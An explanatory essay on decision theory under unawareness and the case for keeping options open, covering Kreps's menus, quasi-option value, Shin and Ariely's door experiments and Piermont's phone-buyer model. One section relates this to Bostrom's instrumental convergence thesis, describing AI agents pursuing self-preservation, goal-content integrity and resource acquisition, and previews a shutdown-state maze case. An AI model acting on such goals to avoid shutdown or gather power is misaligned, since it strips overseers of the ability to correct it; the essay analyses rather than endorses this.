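# Awareness of one's own unawareness and the value of keeping options open

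## Knowing that one is unaware, and the argument for keeping options open

In decision theory, an agent is *unaware* of a possibility when she does not have it in mind at all. This differs from having considered the possibility and judged it unlikely. An agent is *aware of her own unawareness* when she knows there may be actions, outcomes or circumstances she has not thought of. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of unawareness since the late 1980s. Steele and Stefánsson note in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that philosophers took up the subject only recently.

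Much of the interest in the topic comes from the practical advice that someone who expects surprises should avoid limiting her future choices. The economist David Kreps gave a version of this advice in 1992, in a passage that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini quote in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (1998). Kreps wrote that a person who knows that unforeseen events may happen will not commit today to everything she will later do, and will want to keep "some ability to adapt to those events". If the advice is sound for people, it may also be sound for advanced AI systems, which is a worry because an agent can keep its options open by gathering power and resources.

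The standard theory of choice seems to leave no room for such advice. In the version Leonard Savage published in 1954, the agent starts with a complete list of *states*, the ways the world might be, so nothing can happen that she has not listed. She knows what each of her actions would lead to in each state. She gives every state a probability and every outcome a utility, and picks the action with the highest *expected utility*, the sum of the utilities weighted by the probabilities.

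Real lists have gaps. Steele and Stefánsson tell a stylised story about a conservationist in Australia in the 1920s who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on digging it up by hand, and she considers two states: the moth eats the cactus or it doesn't. She misses the possibility that the moth will become a pest itself. She also misses some of her own options, such as a chemical that attacks only the cactus. (The real moth did its job. Other imported pest controls in Australia did not turn out so well.)

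### A tenant in three conditions

The same book distinguishes the relevant states of mind with the example of a tenant who is thinking of buying a flat because she has heard that her rent may go up. She is *uncertain* whether it will, meaning that she has both possibilities in mind and can say how likely she finds each.

Her landlord might also sell the flat, in which case she would have to leave. If this has not crossed her mind, she is *unaware* of it, even if she knows what a sale is. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection, so a familiar possibility that slips her mind falls outside her awareness just as an undiscovered law of physics does. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, distinguishes uncertainty, where the agent lacks information about which event will occur, from unawareness,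 where she lacks a conception of the event and may never have thought of it.

Suppose she still has not thought of a sale, but has rented before and remembers that landlords have surprised her. She adds a column to her table and labels it with question marks.

| | Rent goes up | Rent stays the same or falls | ??? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep renting | stays, pays more | stays on present terms | ? |
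| Buy | owns, escapes the rise | owns, might have rented cheaply | ? |

She is now *aware of her unawareness*. The extra column is a *catch-all outcome*, a placeholder for whatever she cannot yet describe. When she thinks of a possible sale, she undergoes *awareness growth*, and part of the catch-all becomes an ordinary column with a heading.

### Why unawareness is not probability zero

The tenant has to think about an event to give it probability zero, so the missing column shouldn't be modeled as one to which she gives probability zero. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, quote Schipper's remark that it is nonsensical to say one assigns an event probability zero because one is unaware of it. Giving a sale probability zero would also make the tenant certain that there will be no sale, but if she has never thought about a sale,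 she hasn't thought about its absence either. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) builds in this symmetry, so that an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation.

A question can distinguish being unaware of an event from giving it probability zero. Suppose a friend asks the tenant, "Have you considered that your landlord might sell?" The question provides no evidence about the landlord, so if the tenant had already given a sale probability zero, she has no reason to change her mind. If she was unaware of the possibility, she may now see that her table was incomplete and redo the calculation. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) uses this test to justify treating a change of belief as a change of awareness. Dekel and colleagues had already observed that when an event is unforeseen, an empty statement such as "it might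 or might not happen" can alter a decision.

The rule for updating probabilities supports the same conclusion. Let D be any piece of evidence that the tenant considered possible. If P(sale) = 0, then P(sale | D) = P(sale and D) / P(D) = 0. No evidence that she considered possible can raise the probability above zero, whereas an unaware tenant never assigned a probability to a sale and has to choose one when the possibility comes to mind.

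In a single choice, being unaware of a possibility can look the same as giving it probability zero. Dekel and colleagues describe a model by Modica, Rustichini and Tallon in which the agent tacitly fills in a default for whatever she has not considered. In some settings she then behaves exactly as if she had given everything else probability zero. An agent who doesn't suspect that she is missing anything will take no precautions. In one example from Dekel and colleagues, a short contract has an advantage over a long one because the parties can foresee the near future better than the distant future. Only someone who suspects that she has left something out of the long contract can see that as an advantage.

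### How anyone can know it

Knowing that one is unaware of a specific possibility is a contradiction. A tenant cannot think "I am unaware that my landlord might sell", because the thought brings the sale to mind. But she can think "there may be something about this flat that I haven't thought of". Write K for "she knows that" and U(x) for "she is unaware of x". K U(x) is never true for any particular x, but K(there is an x such that U(x)) can be true. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* supplies a logic in which sentences of this second kind make sense, and notes that such knowledge comes up often in real life. Schipper (2022), in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, recalls economics seminars at the University of Bonn where, as an undergraduate, he could tell that the speakers were making claims but not what the claims were about.

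The standard list of states cannot represent even plain unawareness, never mind knowledge of it. The proof, which Schipper credits to Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, is short enough to give in words. It uses four conditions:

- If an agent is unaware of an event, she does not know that she does not know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
- If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
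- She knows whatever is true in every state on the list.

Suppose she is unaware of a sale. By the third condition, she is also unaware of her unawareness of the sale. By the first, she then does not know that she does not know of this unawareness. But by the second, she does not know of it in any state, and by the fourth, she knows whatever is true in every state. She therefore does know that she does not know of it. This is a contradiction, so she cannot be unaware of the sale. Theorists usually avoid this result by giving the agent a shorter or coarser list of possibilities than their own.

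An agent who can know that she is unaware still has to judge when to suspect it. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at how new and complicated the situation is, and how often similar situations have surprised her before. Someone who goes to a film festival expects to find directors and genres that she cannot name beforehand, which is partly why she goes. Their example at the other extreme is solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried anything on that scale, and they think it is bound to have side effects that nobody can yet describe.

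### The argument

The advice to keep options open can now be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. I expect to discover options that I cannot now name.
2. Some of them will be better than those I know.
3. My present choices differ in how many of these discoveries I could still use.
4. Keeping room for the discoveries costs less than I expect it to bring.

So I should prefer the flexible choice.

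An *option* here is an action open to the agent now or later, whether or not she knows of it. The premises differ more than the list suggests, and the nine cases that follow depend on different ones.

History supports Premise 1. Karni and Vierø, two economists who model awareness growth, cite the discoveries of HIV and the structure of DNA as things that people could not have imagined or described beforehand. But these are discoveries about the world, while the premise is about discovering options. Formal work has mostly been about unknown states and outcomes. Svetlova and van Elst complained in 2014 that economists had largely left the set of available actions out of the discussion. Steele and Stefánsson think their own model probably covers options too, but they leave to future work whether options raise puzzles of their own. Two cases test the premise. The case of the phone buyer who will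 not commit to any plan tests whether someone's choices can reveal an expectation of discovery, as distinct from ordinary uncertainty. The case of the agent that must search for actions it does not know concerns how discoveries come about, since an agent that never looks has little reason to expect any.

Premise 2 is optimistic, because an agent whose awareness grows may discover a side effect instead of an opportunity. Steele and Stefánsson describe a policy-maker who would favour geoengineering in every event she can list but still decides against it, because she gives the catch-all a high enough probability and a low enough utility to outweigh those events. Her decision is consistent with maximising expected utility, but it rests only on a feeling about what the catch-all might contain. A more hopeful policy-maker could use the same table to justify going ahead. The case of two medicines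 with side effects no one can yet name addresses this difficulty.

Premise 3 requires the agent to be able to compare how much room her choices leave, which is easy when she can list everything. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, defines a *preference for flexibility* over *menus*, which are sets of options from which one will choose later. It requires that a menu be at least as good as every smaller menu contained in it. The case of the menu and the dammed valley tests premises 3 and 4 under ordinary uncertainty, without unawareness, and so provides a baseline for the rest. Unawareness makes the comparison harder. Renting looks like the flexible choice for the tenant, since she can give notice, while a buyer has to find another buyer. But she overlooked the possibility that the landlord would sell, which would take the flat away from her as a tenant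 and would not have affected her as an owner. The unawareness that gives her a reason to keep options open can also make her misjudge how many options each choice leaves.

Premise 4 carries most of the load. Let p be the probability that a better option turns up in time, g the average gain from it, q the share of such discoveries that the agent could still use after a given choice, and c the extra cost of the flexible choice. Flexibility is worth buying when

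p × g × (q after the flexible choice − q after the committed choice) > c.

Suppose that a three-year lease would save the tenant 600 euros over renewing year by year. She estimates a one in five chance that a better opportunity will arise, and thinks it would be worth 5,000 euros to her on average. She could take any such opportunity if she renewed yearly, but only one in four under the long lease. Flexibility is then worth 0.2 × 5,000 × 0.75 = 750 euros to her, so she should renew yearly. If the chance is only one in ten, flexibility is worth 375 euros, and she should sign the long lease. Premises 1, 2 and 3 hold in both cases. The choice depends on her estimate of how often something she cannot describe will arise and how profitable it will be, and she can base that estimate only on the record of past surprises. The donor who saves until she understands more faces the same problem with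 much larger sums, and her money does no good while she waits.

### The question about AI

Researchers who worry about advanced AI reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means. The *instrumental convergence thesis* states that attaining several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many different situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values.

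The paper discusses five candidates:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists later can still work towards its goal.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent whose final goal changes will stop working towards the present one.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning tends to produce better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
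- Resource acquisition: with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

Bostrom qualifies these claims. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources forever to recheck the count, but only if doing so had no relevant downside. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that cannot expand easily or that have rivals of similar strength. Bostrom also notes that an agent can lose good deals if others cannot trust it to keep its side, which gives it a reason to bind itself. Premise 4 has to account for this disadvantage of flexibility.

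People often, and understandably, add keeping options open to the list, though it is not one of the five. Survival and resources are useful for so many goals largely because they let an agent do more later. An agent that has been switched off has no options, and spare energy or money can go into plans that nobody has made yet.

Still, the two arguments start from different gaps in knowledge. In Bostrom's, an observer tries to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal, though the agent itself may know exactly what it wants and how to get it. In the argument from unawareness, the agent knows its goal but is unaware of some of the things it could do. It is also unclear that staying flexible requires acquiring anything, since the policy-maker who holds off on geoengineering keeps her options open by leaving things as they are.

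The remaining cases test whether the argument for flexibility leads to power, meaning the ability to achieve one's goals or a range of possible goals. The case of the agent in a maze with a shutdown state concerns premise 3, because one can count exactly the options each move leaves open and ask how many goals favour the move that leaves more. The case of the machine with randomly drawn desires tests the step from premise 3 to the conclusion by asking whether leaving more choices open makes an action likelier when nothing is known about the agent's desires. The case of the traveller who carries spare money returns to premise 4, then goes beyond the conclusion by moving from carrying one's own reserve to *resource control*, the ability to allocate or withhold things that other people need. The experiments on AI agents concern conduct rather than reasons, and bear on whether existing systems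 act as the conclusion recommends.

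## Choosing a menu and damming a valley: flexibility under ordinary uncertainty

Much of the case for keeping options open applies even to an agent who is aware of every possibility, as long as she doesn't know which one will come true and expects to know more by the time she has to choose. Economists worked out this simpler case in the 1970s, and their results show how much of the argument for flexibility depends on unawareness.

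### A diner who does not yet know her tastes

A diner books a table in the morning and orders in the evening, so in the morning she is choosing between menus. If she already knew what she would feel like eating, she would judge every menu by the best dish on it. A restaurant that combined two menus would then be worth no more to her than the better of the two. Kreps set out in 1979 to describe people who sometimes like the combined menu better than either part. He made three assumptions about how such a person ranks menus:

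- She can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are consistent: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- She has a preference for flexibility, so she never ranks a menu below a smaller one contained in it.
- If adding certain dishes to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a longer version of that menu does not improve the longer one either.

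For a finite set of dishes, Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when one can write the value of a menu M as

V(M) = Σₛ max u(x, s), with the maximum taken over the dishes x on M.

Here s ranges over the tastes she might have in the evening, and u(x, s) is how good dish x would be under taste s, multiplied by the probability of that taste. She behaves as if she picked the best available dish for each possible taste and added up the resulting values of u.

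Suppose she has two equally likely tastes. Under the first, steak is worth 10 to her and fish is worth 4; under the second, steak is worth 2 and fish is worth 9.

| Menu | Best dish under taste 1 | Best dish under taste 2 | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Fish only | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Steak and fish | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

If she had to choose one dish in the morning, she would choose fish. A restaurant that serves both is worth 3 points more to her, so she would accept a longer walk or worse service if the inconvenience took away fewer than 3 points.

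The extra value comes entirely from dishes she might order. Add a soup worth 3 under taste 1 and 8 under taste 2. It would raise the steak-only menu from 6 to 9, but it adds nothing to a menu that already has steak and fish, since she would never order it there. By the third axiom, it also adds nothing to any longer menu that has both. Counting dishes is therefore a poor way to measure flexibility. (The same kind of sum, with goals in place of tastes, comes back as a definition of power in the case of the agent in a maze with a shutdown state.)

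*Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 2013) shows that, under one natural measure of flexibility, giving flexible choices credit on top of their expected utility would be double counting. It calls an action *brittle* to the extent that it falls short, on average, of whatever would have been best in each outcome. If the diner orders steak in the morning, she falls short by 0 points under taste 1 and 7 under taste 2, an average of 3.5. If she orders fish, she falls short by 6 and 0, an average of 3. Fish is less brittle, and it also has the higher expected utility. The two rankings always agree because the average of the best values is the same whatever she does, so the action with the smallest average shortfall has the highest expected utility.

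### A valley that can be dammed but not restored

The diner loses only an evening if she picks the wrong restaurant. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied irreversible choices.

Suppose a planner can dam a valley now or wait. Damming it immediately brings in 1 now and 4 later, a total of 5. If she waits, she gets nothing now, but she can still build later and collect the 4. The intact valley will later be worth 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing. The value of waiting depends on whether she will learn the valley's worth before she has to decide again.

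- Without learning, she will face the same odds later as she does today. Keeping the valley is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average and damming it is worth 4, so she will dam it. Waiting is worth 4.
- With learning, she will keep the valley if it turns out to be valuable and dam it if not. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8.

Damming now is worth 5 whether or not she expects to learn more about the valley, because the news is no use to her once the valley is under water. So she should wait if she expects to learn more and build at once if she doesn't. A planner who replaced the valley's uncertain value with its average of 3 would build now in both cases, which is wrong if she expects to learn more. These results don't depend on a dislike of risk, since all the figures are plain averages.

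The difference between 5.8 and 4 is the *quasi-option value*, the extra worth of preservation that comes from being able to learn. In the inequality for premise 4, the probability of a better opportunity is 0.3, the gain from it is 10 − 4 = 6, and the last factor is 1 because she can use the opportunity only if she has waited. The product, 0.3 × 6 × 1 = 1.8, is greater than the income of 1 she gives up now. The *irreversibility effect*, a term from Henry's paper, is the change in the decision when someone who expects more information chooses a less irreversible course.

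The OECD notes that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. In the example, she should build if either of the first two is missing. If the valley were certain to be worth 3, waiting would be worth only 4. If she could remove the dam later at no cost, she would collect the 1 now and still respond to the news, for a total of 6.8.

The advice depends on the numbers even when all the conditions hold. If the news arrives in time with probability r, waiting is worth 4 + 1.8r, which exceeds 5 only if r is above 5/9. If she is sure to learn but less hopeful about the valley, waiting is still better as long as the chance that the valley is valuable exceeds one in six. Without learning, that chance would have to exceed one in two, so the prospect of learning changes her decision only when the chance is between one in six and one in two.

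Economists also use "option value" in a second sense, which comes from Dixit and Pindyck's work on investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning given that one preserves, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of preserving when one can learn. For the valley, the first is 1.8 and the second is 5.8 − 5 = 0.8. The second is the amount the planner would lose by building today.

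### When expecting to learn favours the irreversible choice

In the valley example, someone who expects to learn more should commit less. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, tested this as a general rule on several decisions and found that it does not always hold.

The rule does hold when the irreversible choice is all or nothing. Better information can raise the value of waiting but cannot lower it, and it does not change the value of the irreversible choice. So if waiting was already the better choice, the prospect of more information cannot reverse that. Epstein also confirms the rule for a planner who can pave any share of a stretch of farmland but cannot turn a road back into a farm. The more she expects to learn before the next round of building, the less she paves now. But if she would want more farmland than she has left, whichever of two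 reports she received, being able to tell the reports apart does not affect what she should do today.

The rule fails for saving. Saving looks like the flexible choice, because spent money is gone. In Epstein's model, a person spreads her wealth over three periods, and the return on what she carries from the second period to the third is uncertain. She may learn something about that return before deciding how much to spend in the second period. Her relative risk aversion, α, describes how quickly extra spending loses its appeal.

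Suppose she has 100 euros for three years and cares equally about each year. Money saved in the first year earns nothing, while money saved in the second year is equally likely to quadruple or to shrink to a quarter. The table shows how much she should save in the first year.

| α | If she will not learn the return in time | If she will learn it before year two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
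| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

The prospect of learning gives her a reason to save more, because she will be able to use her savings better. It also gives her a reason to spend more today, because the same savings will leave her better off later. The reason to save is stronger when α is below 1, the reason to spend is stronger when α is above 1, and the two cancel when α is exactly 1.

Epstein's last example is a firm that has to order machinery before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers after learning more. If workers can easily replace machines, better information leads the firm to order less machinery and adjust by hiring. If they cannot, it may order more, because it could not take advantage of a high price without enough machines. In that second case, the larger irreversible purchase gives the firm more room to respond, so premise 3 can be hard to apply even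 without unawareness.

A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and that it is sure to hold if information is worth more to a more flexible agent. The valley meets this condition because information is worth nothing after the dam is built. The saver with α = 2 does not, because news about returns matters less to her well-being the more she has saved. The paper still finds that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to trade spending in one period for spending in another, which corresponds to a high α in Epstein's savings model. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some conclusions about the value of waiting change once the planner can develop part of the land instead of all or none.

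In some decisions, every option has effects that can't be undone. A government that delays cutting carbon emissions lets carbon dioxide build up in the atmosphere, where it stays for a very long time. A government that acts early spends money on equipment that it cannot resell for what it paid. The rule "avoid what you can't undo" counts against both choices, so the government has to compare the two losses.

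### Tastes as stand-ins for the unforeseen

So far the diner and the planner could list everything that might happen. Kreps (1992), in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, used the menu formula to model people who cannot make such a list.

Kreps could do this because the theory starts from how the diner ranks menus, rather than from a list of events. The theorist works backwards from the ranking to a set of tastes that would account for it, which economists call her *subjective state space*. Each "state" is only a taste she might have in the evening, and the formula doesn't include what would cause it. She may want fish because of a hot afternoon, or because of something that has never crossed her mind. As long as she senses that something might make her want fish, she will pay for a menu that has it. A person can thus have a fairly complete view of how her wants might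 change while being unaware of much of what might change them.

In Kreps's original version, a theorist can infer only loosely from someone's ranking of menus what her possible tastes are. The diner's three menus would still be worth 6, 6.5 and 9.5 if taste 1 had a probability of only 0.2, with steak worth 25 and fish 10 under taste 1, and steak worth 1.25 and fish 5.625 under taste 2. The theorist therefore cannot tell from her choice of restaurant whether a taste matters to her because it is likely or because a lot is at stake if it occurs. In *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini let menus contain lotteries over dishes as well as dishes. They showed that the ranking then determines the set of tastes essentially uniquely, but not their probabilities. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a shorter menu because they want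 to commit themselves.

Even a unique set of tastes does not settle whether the diner is unaware of anything. Two diners might rank all menus in the same way, although one has listed every reason she might want fish and given each a probability, while the other only has the impression that her evenings rarely go as planned. The same formula describes both. Dekel and his co-authors recognised this difficulty and left both interpretations open. Their agent might be unable to think of all the outside events that matter, or she might equally foresee everything and maximise expected utility. *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, a review of the field by Svetlova and van Elst (2012), classifies menu models under unawareness. That fits the models' purpose, but the choices themselves are just as consistent with ordinary uncertainty. To find behaviour that reveals unawareness, one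 has to look at other choices, such as the phone buyer's refusal to commit to any plan.

Chávez and Shachter imagine a planner ferrying passengers across a dangerous river, who prepares for a broken oar and a sudden storm but loses everyone to a leak in the boat. In their view, an agent can plan flexibly only for the possibilities she has listed. They hope that how well a plan handles listed surprises gives some clue to how it will handle others, but they don't prove this, and their boat example shows how it might not.

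### Tastes the diner overlooked

We can learn more by also observing what the diner orders. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) combines her ranking of menus in the morning with how often she orders each dish in the evening. If she pays extra for a restaurant with salad and then orders steak every time, she was probably wrong to think she would sometimes want salad.

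Two conditions link the diner's morning choice of menu to her evening choice of dish. If adding a dish makes a menu strictly better for her, she must sometimes order that dish. Conversely, if she sometimes orders a dish, and not just to break a tie, adding it must have made the menu strictly better for her. Given the standard assumptions about each stage, both conditions hold exactly when a single set of tastes, with a single set of probabilities, accounts for her choices at both stages. Her orders also determine the probabilities, which her menu choices alone do not. If she orders steak on half of her evenings, taste 1 has probability 0.5 and not 0.2.

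When only the first condition holds, Ahn and Sarver can describe the diner as foreseeing some of her tastes perfectly and overlooking the rest. Suppose she would give up nothing to have noodles on the menu as well. Over a hundred evenings at a restaurant that serves them, she orders steak 40 times, fish 40 times and noodles 20 times. She correctly expected to want steak as often as fish, but she overlooked a taste for noodles that comes up one evening in five.

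This comes closer to detecting unawareness than menus alone do, but a diner who had thought about noodles and given them probability zero would leave the same record. The method also needs many observations of someone who doesn't change, and a real diner would start looking for noodles after the first few bowls. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge this second problem and think any theory based on choices will share it.

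In the noodle example, plain unawareness also leads the diner to undervalue flexibility. She pays too little for a long menu because she has overlooked one of her own tastes. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge in a footnote that a diner who suspects she has overlooked a taste would be more realistic, but they say that modelling her is beyond their scope.

### Paying to keep doors open

The opposite mistake is to give something up for options one will never use. Ahn and Sarver mention this as a sign that someone values freedom of choice for its own sake. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) had already looked for a similar mistake in the laboratory.

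Participants played a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Clicking inside a room paid a small random sum, while clicking on another door moved the player to that room and paid nothing. Everyone had a fixed number of clicks, so each move meant giving up one payment. For half of the participants in the first experiment, all the doors stayed available. For the others, every click shrank the two doors they were not using by a fifteenth of the original width. A door ignored for 15 clicks disappeared permanently, but a single click on it before then restored it to full size.

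In this experiment, 157 participants had 100 clicks each, and all three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click. Anyone who picked a room and stayed there would have earned the most. Players whose doors never shrank switched rooms 7.47 times on average, while those with shrinking doors switched 16.70 times. Compared with staying in one room, switching cost the two groups 8% and 14% of their earnings, respectively.

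They could not have known at the start that the rooms were equally good, so some of this was sensible exploration. The second experiment therefore gave some of its 105 participants a practice round and told others that the averages were the same. They switched somewhat less, but shrinking doors still raised the number of switches by about as much. Players facing shrinking doors were also more likely to enter a room, click once and come straight back, which used up three clicks and from which they learned almost nothing. In the third experiment, some players paid a fee of 3 cents for every switch on top of the lost click. The fee reduced switching a little, but participants with shrinking doors still switched 13.26 times, compared with 5.36 for the rest.

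Shin and Ariely tested why people do this in their fourth experiment, where some players could bring back a vanished door at any time for 0, 6 or 30 cents. If people want flexibility, free recovery should make them worry less about doors vanishing, because a door they can always reopen for free is as good as one that never closes.

| Condition in the fourth experiment | Average number of switches |
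|---|---|
| Doors never shrink | 6.06 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.76 |
| Doors vanish, recovery is free | 10.38 |
| Doors vanish, recovery costs 6 cents | 13.00 |
| Doors vanish, recovery costs 30 cents | 12.12 |

Neither free recovery nor the price made a statistically reliable difference to players with vanishing doors. Shin and Ariely conclude that people mainly dislike seeing an option disappear, and care less about what they could do with it. With only 91 people spread over five conditions, the study may have missed a modest effect of flexibility. Still, the result is a warning about premise 4, because someone who estimates an option's value from how much she would hate to lose it will tend to overestimate it.

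People do respond to the better reasons for flexibility. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversebility effect*, subjects who expected more information before a later investment decision chose less irreversible positions, as Henry's theory predicts. The door game may also make people look more foolish than they are. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) ran a variant with nine options and found that people give up inferior options more readily when the differences between options are easier to see.

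Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, go further and argue that keeping options alive can be a sound habit applied in the wrong setting. An animal that feeds in one place uses up the food there and will soon need another place to feed. They had 63 students play the game in three imaginary casinos. Players heard rumours that the longer one stayed, the machines paid less in one casino, more in another and the same in the third. In fact none of the machines changed. In the casino with steady payments, the threat of closure raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9, which confirms the original finding. The threat had its largest effect where players expected the machines to pay less over time, which is where having another room available would be most useful. But a room that closed in these casinos stayed closed, so the foraging account does not yet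 explain why Shin and Ariely's players kept doors open even when they could have reopened them for free.

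## A phone buyer who will not commit to any plan

Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, describes a choice that shows whether someone is unaware of something or merely uncertain, which a diner's choice of restaurant cannot show. Hal will get a new phone in six months. His mother, Avril, will buy it for him, and he has to give her instructions today. He can give her a *contingent plan*, which tells her which phone to buy in each event that he can describe.

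Suppose first that Hal has heard of every phone that will be on sale and is unsure only about prices. Phone x is worth 12 to him if its price falls and 6 if it doesn't, and he thinks there is a 50% chance of a price cut. Phone y is worth 8 either way. If he had to name a single phone today, he would name x, which is worth 9 on average. If he could wait, he would buy x after a price cut and y otherwise, for an average of 10. But he can get the same average by telling Avril today to buy x if the price falls and y if it doesn't. Avril buys nothing until the news is in, so Hal loses nothing by deciding early. The planner in the valley had no such plan available, because building the dam at once would have destroyed the valley before the news came.

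Now suppose Hal suspects that there is a phone he has never heard of and would like better than x and y. He can add any number of clauses about prices, but he cannot write "buy z" because z isn't on his list, so no plan he writes can remove his reason to wait. Piermont calls him *introspectively* unaware, meaning that he is aware of his own unawareness. If it had never occurred to him that his list might be missing a phone, he would be *naively* unaware and content with his plan.

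### When an acceptable plan exists

Piermont calls a plan *acceptable* if Hal knows today that, whatever he has learned by the time of purchase,

- the phone that the plan prescribes will exist, and
- he will not know of any phone that he would rather have.

The second condition only requires a plan to do as well as Hal would do himself, knowing what he will know in six months, so the phone it prescribes need not be the best one. Suppose x is the best phone if there is a price cut. If there isn't, x is the worst and one of two other phones, v and w, is the best, but Hal still won't know which. The plan "x after a price cut, otherwise v" is acceptable even though w may turn out to be better, because waiting would not help him choose between v and w. The plan "x whatever happens" is unacceptable, because without a price cut he would know that he prefers v to x.

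The main theorem about aware agents is that someone who is aware of every option always has an acceptable plan, as long as there are finitely many states. The model also assumes that each state has a best phone, that Hal forgets nothing, and that he knows which phones are on sale by the time he buys. The proof constructs the plan by sorting the states into groups, so that in six months Hal will know which group he is in but won't be able to rule out any state in it. There are finitely many groups, and he can pick out each with a sentence. For each group, the plan names the phone that is best in an arbitrarily chosen state. When the time comes, Hal cannot rule out that state, so he cannot know that some other phone is better.

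Finiteness matters because a plan is a finite list of instructions. If Hal might learn any of infinitely many things, and each would lead him to choose a different phone, no plan could cover them all.

The theorem fails once Hal may be unaware of a phone. In Piermont's counterexample, x is worth 0, y is worth 1 and z is worth 2. There are two possible states, which Hal cannot tell apart until the six months are over. In the first state only x and y exist, and in the second z exists as well. For the first state he can write "y". For the second, x and y both fail, because by then he will know of z and prefer it. Only "z" would do, and he can't write it. Every plan is therefore unacceptable to him. This is so even if the first state is the actual one and Hal isn't missing anything, because the mere possibility that he is missing something is enough. (In Piermont's own version Hal already has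 z in mind in the second state, so he could tell the states apart by checking his own thoughts. Letting him discover z only later removes this oddity, and the result still holds.)

### What a refusal reveals

Conversely, another theorem shows that if there are finitely many states and Hal finds every plan unacceptable, he knows that there may be something he is unaware of. Otherwise he would be aware of every phone in every state he considers possible, and the first theorem would guarantee him an acceptable plan. So if Hal can have any plan he likes and still pays to delay, uncertainty alone cannot explain his choice. Piermont proves that no ranking of menus that satisfies Kreps's axioms can rule out uncertainty alone as the explanation.

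A researcher who wants to observe this can't ask Hal whether he would wait for phone z, because the question would tell him about z. Piermont therefore has Hal supply the options. Hal writes down the plan he likes best and states δ, the smallest payment for which he would bind himself to it. The researcher then draws an amount d at random. If d is at least δ, Hal receives d and Avril follows the plan. If d is smaller, he receives nothing and chooses in six months. Hal does best to state δ honestly, because overstating it could lose him a payment he would have been glad to take, and understating it could bind him for too little. Someone with an acceptable plan will report zero.

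In practice, people may also refuse to commit because they enjoy choosing or find it tedious to write the plan. Piermont mentions another reason, which applies to contracts between people. If the plan depends on what Hal knows and no court can verify that, he may prefer to delay even if he is aware of everything.

A price of zero doesn't prove full awareness either. Hal may be sure that there are phones he hasn't heard of and still accept a plan, because he doesn't expect to hear of them in time or doesn't expect them to be better. He may also have a reason to bind himself. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) notes that people who expect temptation will pay for commitment, and gives the example of leaving credit cards at home before going to a casino. If Hal fears overspending in the shop, that fear could cancel out his wish to wait. If these other motives are ruled out, a positive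 price shows that he accepts something like premises 1 and 2 of the argument for flexibility, but not whether he is right to accept them.

### Describing a phone one cannot name

Hal cannot write "buy whichever phone is best in six months," because a plan in Piermont's model has to name a phone for each event. In real life, this instruction would work only if Avril could compare the phones by Hal's standards, and she would then be making the delayed choice for him.

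There is something in between, though. Hal could write "buy the phone that wins the magazine's annual test" without knowing what the winner will be or why it will win. Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, study people who have a concept without knowing what defines it, such as a shopper who has read about quantum computers but couldn't say what makes a computer quantum. In one of their examples, a buyer wants a certain computer only if it has a property Q, of which she is unaware. She does know of another property, P, and she has the concept of a quantum computer. There are three possible states:

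| State | Has P | Has Q | Counts as a quantum computer | Would she want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |

She cannot ask for Q. Asking for a quantum computer isn't safe either, because the term means something else in state 3 and she would get a machine she doesn't want. But a contract to buy the machine if it has P and is a quantum computer gives it to her only in state 1. Halpern and Piermont prove that such contracts can realise all the gains from trade in the actual state if both parties are aware of the same things and value objects only for properties and concepts they can express.

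This makes Piermont's result less important in practice, because some people who refuse every plan that names its options would probably accept one that describes them. The method still requires the buyer to have heard of a suitable concept, so it cannot help someone who has never heard of quantum computers.

### What waiting is worth

A plan is unacceptable if Hal considers even one state possible, however unlikely, in which he would know of something better. We can therefore use the theorems to work out when he might pay to wait, but not how much he would pay.

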